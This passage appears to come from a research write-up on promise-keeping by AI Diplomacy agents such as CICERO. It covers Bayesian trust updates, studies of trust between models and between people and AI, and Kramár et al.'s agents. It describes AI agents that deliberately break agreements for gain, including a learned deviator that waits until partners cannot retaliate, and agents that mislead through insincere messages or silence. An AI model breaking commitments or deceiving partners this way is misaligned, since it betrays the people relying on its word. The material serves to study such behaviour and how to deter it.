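| Promise given no weight | The agent chooses the same orders whether or not the prompt contains the promise. | Reruns with the promise present and absent |
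| Wrong order | The plan still contains the promised order at the deadline, but the submitted order differs. | The final plan, the agent's raw output and any error messages |
| Misleading silence | The agent leaves out information that it would share if the recipient's orders were certain to stay the same. | Rejected candidate messages and the reasons for rejecting them |

A broken promise can have more than one cause at once. An agent may forget a promise it never meant to keep, and forgetting it doesn't make the promise sincere.

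With CICERO, most of the evidence could come from the planner and the filters. A prompted agent's saved plan is a weaker substitute, and a researcher should check whether it influences the orders. One test is to replace England's written plan with a different one before the model call that generates the orders. If the orders don't change, the plan wasn't guiding them, and a contradiction between the plan and a message is weak evidence about whether the message was sincere.

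In an invented example, England's agent promises France support into Holland but sends the fleet to Norway. The plan it saved before the promise contains the support order, which is evidence that the promise was sincere. A researcher then runs three versions of the order call 20 times each.

| Version of the order prompt | Runs in which England supports France |
|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 20 |
| With the exact promise added | 6 of 20 |
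| Without Germany's warning about Russia | 17 of 20 |

Forgetting explains little of the broken promise, because the reminder hardly changes the result. The warning about Russia explains most of it, so England made the promise sincerely and later dropped it. The researcher should still read what England wrote to France after the warning arrived. If England already planned to move the fleet to Norway when it told France that the support was on its way, that later message was insincere.

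## What broken commitments do to trust and results

England may know that it dropped its promise because of the news about Russia, and a researcher with the saved plans could confirm this. France sees only that the North Sea fleet went to Norway, and it has to decide how much to trust England before they next negotiate.

### What France can infer from one broken promise

Suppose France thinks that partners come in two kinds. A loyal partner means its promises but breaks 10% of them by mistake, while a disloyal one breaks 60%. France starts out 80% sure that England is loyal. All these numbers are invented. When England breaks a promise, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives France's new belief:

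$$P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{broken}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.20} = 0.40$$

One broken promise cuts France's belief that its partner is loyal from 80% to 40%. If loyal partners broke promises by mistake only 2% of the time, the same broken promise would cut that belief to about 12%.

| Mistake rate of loyal partners | France's belief after one broken promise | Chance that a loyal partner breaks at least one promise in ten |
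|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 18% |
| 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30% | 67% | 97% |

An honest agent that makes many errors therefore loses trust it deserves. At a mistake rate of 10%, a loyal England will probably break at least one of its first ten promises. It must then keep three promises in a row to bring France's confidence back to at least its starting level.

Frequent errors also make real betrayal harder to recognise. At a mistake rate of 2%, a broken promise is strong evidence against England. At 30%, France would still think England was probably loyal after a broken promise, so a disloyal England could attack, apologise for a mistake and be believed. If loyal partners broke 60% of their promises, France would learn nothing from a broken promise.

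France can judge the broken promise better by looking at what England did instead. An attack on Belgium with a second fleet in support is hardly ever an accident, so it should lower France's trust in England much further than an order to support Belgium in place, which could easily be a slip.

France also has to guess how often England makes mistakes. If England is an AI agent that errs 10% of the time, but France assumes the 2% rate of a careful person, France's belief will fall to 12% when the evidence justifies a fall only to 40%. The people in CICERO's league games didn't know they were playing an AI, so they presumably judged its mistakes by human standards.

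### Two failures in a row

Under Bayes' rule with fixed rates, the order of events doesn't matter. Two broken promises and eight kept ones leave France with the same belief whether the broken ones came together or years apart. Language models, however, seem to react differently depending on the order.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often a model paid to check a teammate's work. Four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part. The game eliminates an agent that offers a wrong password, but if nobody offers a password, it eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and Chen scripts the fourth to be right or wrong in chosen games.

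With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 when it had no memory of earlier games. When the teammate then failed in two adjacent games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 37% when the two failures were far apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 57% and 24%, and 25% after a single failure. Chen suggests that the models remember a partner as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a more convincing story than two scattered ones.

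These failures were wrong answers rather than broken promises, and Chen ran each pattern of failures only ten times per model. But the finding matters for agents whose errors cluster. If a prompted agent's summary makes a promise to France vague, the agent may rely on that summary for several turns and break the promise in each of them.

After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team. Compared with games in which the teammate was always right, Opus made more checks (2.1 per game, up from 1.3), but Sonnet did not. If Diplomacy agents reacted like Opus, England's broken promise could make France warier of Germany too.

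More suspicion doesn't always make an agent safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost six checks per game even when its scripted teammate had never been wrong. It did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

### How people treat an AI they distrust

People can distrust an agent more than its record justifies. In the 24 games behind *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet the study's detector found fewer broken commitments per message from CICERO than from people.

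The marks were poor evidence of actual lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that players suspected were lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. Players also knew that an AI was in the game and became fairly good at identifying it, so some of their suspicion may have been a reaction to playing a machine. CICERO's contradictions could have added to it, since a player who reads two incompatible messages may think one is a lie.

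People also lied to CICERO more often than to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 3.7% and 0.6%, but these are shares of all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the contrast because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. The study attributes the difference to people believing that CICERO doesn't hold grudges. If so, an agent known to forgive may receive less honest information to plan with.

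CICERO was also less persuasive than people were. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person made the move 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Distrust could explain part of this gap, but so could worse suggestions.

#### Laboratory games with chat

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games against GPT-5.2 or another person. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A single chat before each game raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84% of rounds. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when an AI breaks its word.

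Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. At that rate, one round of punishment is not enough to make defection unprofitable. Defecting against a cooperator earns 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. If both players defect in the next round, the original defector earns 17 points instead of 30, a loss of 13. The game has an 80% chance of continuing, so the expected loss is 10.4 points if the victim always punishes and 5.2 if the victim punishes half the time. Two rounds of punishment, also carried out half the time, would raise the expected loss to about 9.4 points, which is more than the gain from defecting.

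People's beliefs about the machine may affect whether they punish it at all. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), a study of the same kind of game, participants who thought their partner was a rule-based AI reported little emotional reaction to its betrayals, which they attributed to rules that people had written. They also said they would betray such a partner earlier to find out how it punished. These are self-reports about a partner described as rule-based, and participants said they were more careful with a language model.

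When AI models play one another, a model that ignores its own announcements could exploit one that takes them literally.

### When other agents punish broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that punishment changes how much an agent gains by breaking a promise. Its Diplomacy agents exchange formal proposals instead of writing messages, so it is always clear what an agent promised and whether it complied.

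Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of one-turn agreement. In a peace agreement, two agents promise not to attack each other's units or supply centres. In the other, they agree on the exact orders for all their units. When agents had to keep their agreements, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't.

The researchers then let agents break agreements, and built several types:

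| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Baseline negotiator | Keeps every agreement and assumes its partners will too |
| Simple deviator | Makes agreements, then chooses its orders as if it hadn't |
| Conditional deviator | Assumes its partner will comply, and breaks the agreement if that improves its own prospects |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps its agreements, but makes no more with an agent that has broken one with it |
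| Sanctioning agent | Keeps its agreements, but works against an agent that has broken one with it |
| Learned deviator | Keeps its agreements until breaking one brings a large gain and its partners are in a poor position to retaliate |

Against baseline negotiators, conditional deviators won two to three times as often as their opponents. Simple deviators didn't try to exploit anyone and only ignored their own promises while their partners kept theirs, but they still did significantly better than the agents that kept their word.

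#### Lowering the deviator's chances

Binary negotiators reduced the deviators' advantage, and sanctioning agents reduced it more. After agent *j* breaks an agreement with it, a sanctioning agent *i* spends the rest of the game choosing actions that maximise

$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s')$$

Here *V*<sub>i</sub> and *V*<sub>j</sub> are the two agents' estimated chances of winning from the next state of the game, *s′*, and α sets how much weight the sanctioning agent gives to harming the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so the sanctioning agent gave equal weight to lowering the deviator's chance by one percentage point and raising its own by one. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

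The learned deviator gained little by choosing when to break agreements. Kramár and colleagues tuned its two thresholds, one for the gain from breaking an agreement and one for the partners' ability to retaliate, in games against six sanctioning agents. With peace agreements, the best version kept 99.8% of them and won 1.7% more often than its opponents. With agreements on exact orders, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often. If every game had a winner, the 1.7% advantage would mean a win rate of about 14.5%, compared with 14.3% for each opponent.

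When the agent broke a peace agreement, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke one. But it waited for positions where it had much to gain and little to fear, so this figure doesn't mean that breaking the agreement raised its chances of winning to 53.1%.

The arrangement isn't fully stable. Punishing an agent that breaks a promise also hurts the punisher, so agents that keep learning might stop doing it, and breaking promises would then become advantageous again.

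#### Punishing an honest mistake

The sanctioning agents respond to the first breach, whatever its cause. This works in these games, where agents always read agreements correctly and an agent that means to comply does so. But an agent that negotiates in English can misread a promise, forget it or write the wrong order. If an honest agent makes 100 promises in a game and has a 1% chance of breaking each one by mistake, it has a 63% chance of breaking at least one. Its partner would then work against it until the end of the game.

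A more tolerant agent could wait to punish a partner until its belief in the partner's loyalty fell below some level. That would protect honest agents who make mistakes, but it would also let disloyal agents occasionally break a promise without being punished. Reducing the number of mistakes avoids this tradeoff, because agents can then punish broken promises quickly and rarely punish honest partners.

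### How well CICERO coordinated with people

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that messages that don't fit the situation can lead people to ask for an explanation or cooperate with somebody else. If this happened often, CICERO should have fewer successful joint moves than people. The counts below are per-game averages from its league play.

| Source of the orders | Supports given to other players' units | Of these, supports for a move | Coordinated support moves, given or received |
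|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 6.875 | 4.075 | 2.600 |
| CICERO before any dialogue in the turn | 5.775 | 3.550 | 2.075 |
| An agent built for Diplomacy without talking | 7.375 | 3.625 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 3.514 |

A support move is coordinated if the supported unit makes the move. The middle two rows contain orders that the agents would have given in the same positions, not orders they played.

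The first two columns count only the supports a player gave, while the last also counts the supports it received. Dividing 2.600 by 4.075, which gives 64%, therefore doesn't give the share of CICERO's support moves that matched their partner's orders.

Comparisons within the last column are safer. CICERO's final orders produced about 25% more coordinated support moves than its orders from before the dialogue, but people still had about 35% more than CICERO. The agent that ignored dialogue would have given the most support but coordinated the least, because offering support is of little use if the other player doesn't know which move to make.

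The gap between CICERO and people fits the idea that CICERO lost partners because of its errors, but doesn't prove it. CICERO may have proposed fewer joint moves, or chosen plans that depended less on others. The counts also don't include offers that people turned down, which would be a more direct sign of lost trust.

CICERO doesn't seem to have lost many games because of lost trust. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, it won 20 of 24 games against people who suspected its messages twice as often as they suspected one another's. The same study ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Replacing random messages from old games with messages about actual moves gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, and the uncertainty range for that figure included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. CICERO's tactics may be strong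 enough to make up for weak alliances, and a weaker player could suffer much more from losing an ally.

### Why simulated games didn't reward consistency

By contrast, when Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO play against six agents that imitated people, removing the parts that keep its messages sensible and consistent with its plan didn't lower its score.

| Version of CICERO | Average score |
|---|---|
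| Full version | 32.0% ± 1.7% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8% |
| Without intents, and with all filtering off | 35.5% ± 1.8% |
| Sending no messages | 13.7% ± 1.2% |
| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9% |
| Sending many messages, without intents | 52.0% ± 1.9% |

The team's explanation is that CICERO sent more messages without its filters and these opponents ignored the content. The last two rows support this. When both versions were talkative, removing the intents changed the score by only 1.6 points, less than the margin on either score. The gains of about 3.5 points in the quieter games are also modest, and chance could easily produce them if the margins are standard errors.

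These games aren't evidence that consistency is useless. An imitation agent that ignores England's promises can't treat an attack as a broken promise, so England loses nothing by contradicting itself.

In the games that Kramár and colleagues ran, the same conditional deviator won far more often than opponents that ignored its breaches, but far less often than opponents that punished them, provided there were enough punishers. A simulation's estimate of what honesty is worth therefore depends partly on how the opponents treat dishonesty.

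A useful test of CICERO's intents and filters would therefore need opponents that remember promises and react to broken ones about as strongly as people do. It would also need to hold the number of messages constant, so that one version of CICERO couldn't do better than another just by sending more of them.

Before running the full test, a researcher could check whether the opponents react to a broken promise. In half the runs, England would keep its promise to support France into Holland, and in the other half it would break the promise by holding its fleet in the North Sea. These moves would lead to different positions, so the researcher would reset the board to the same position in every run and change only the record of what England had done. England would then make France a new offer, worded the same way each time. If France is equally willing to rely on England in both halves, the researcher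 can't use these opponents to measure how much a broken promise hurts the player who broke it.
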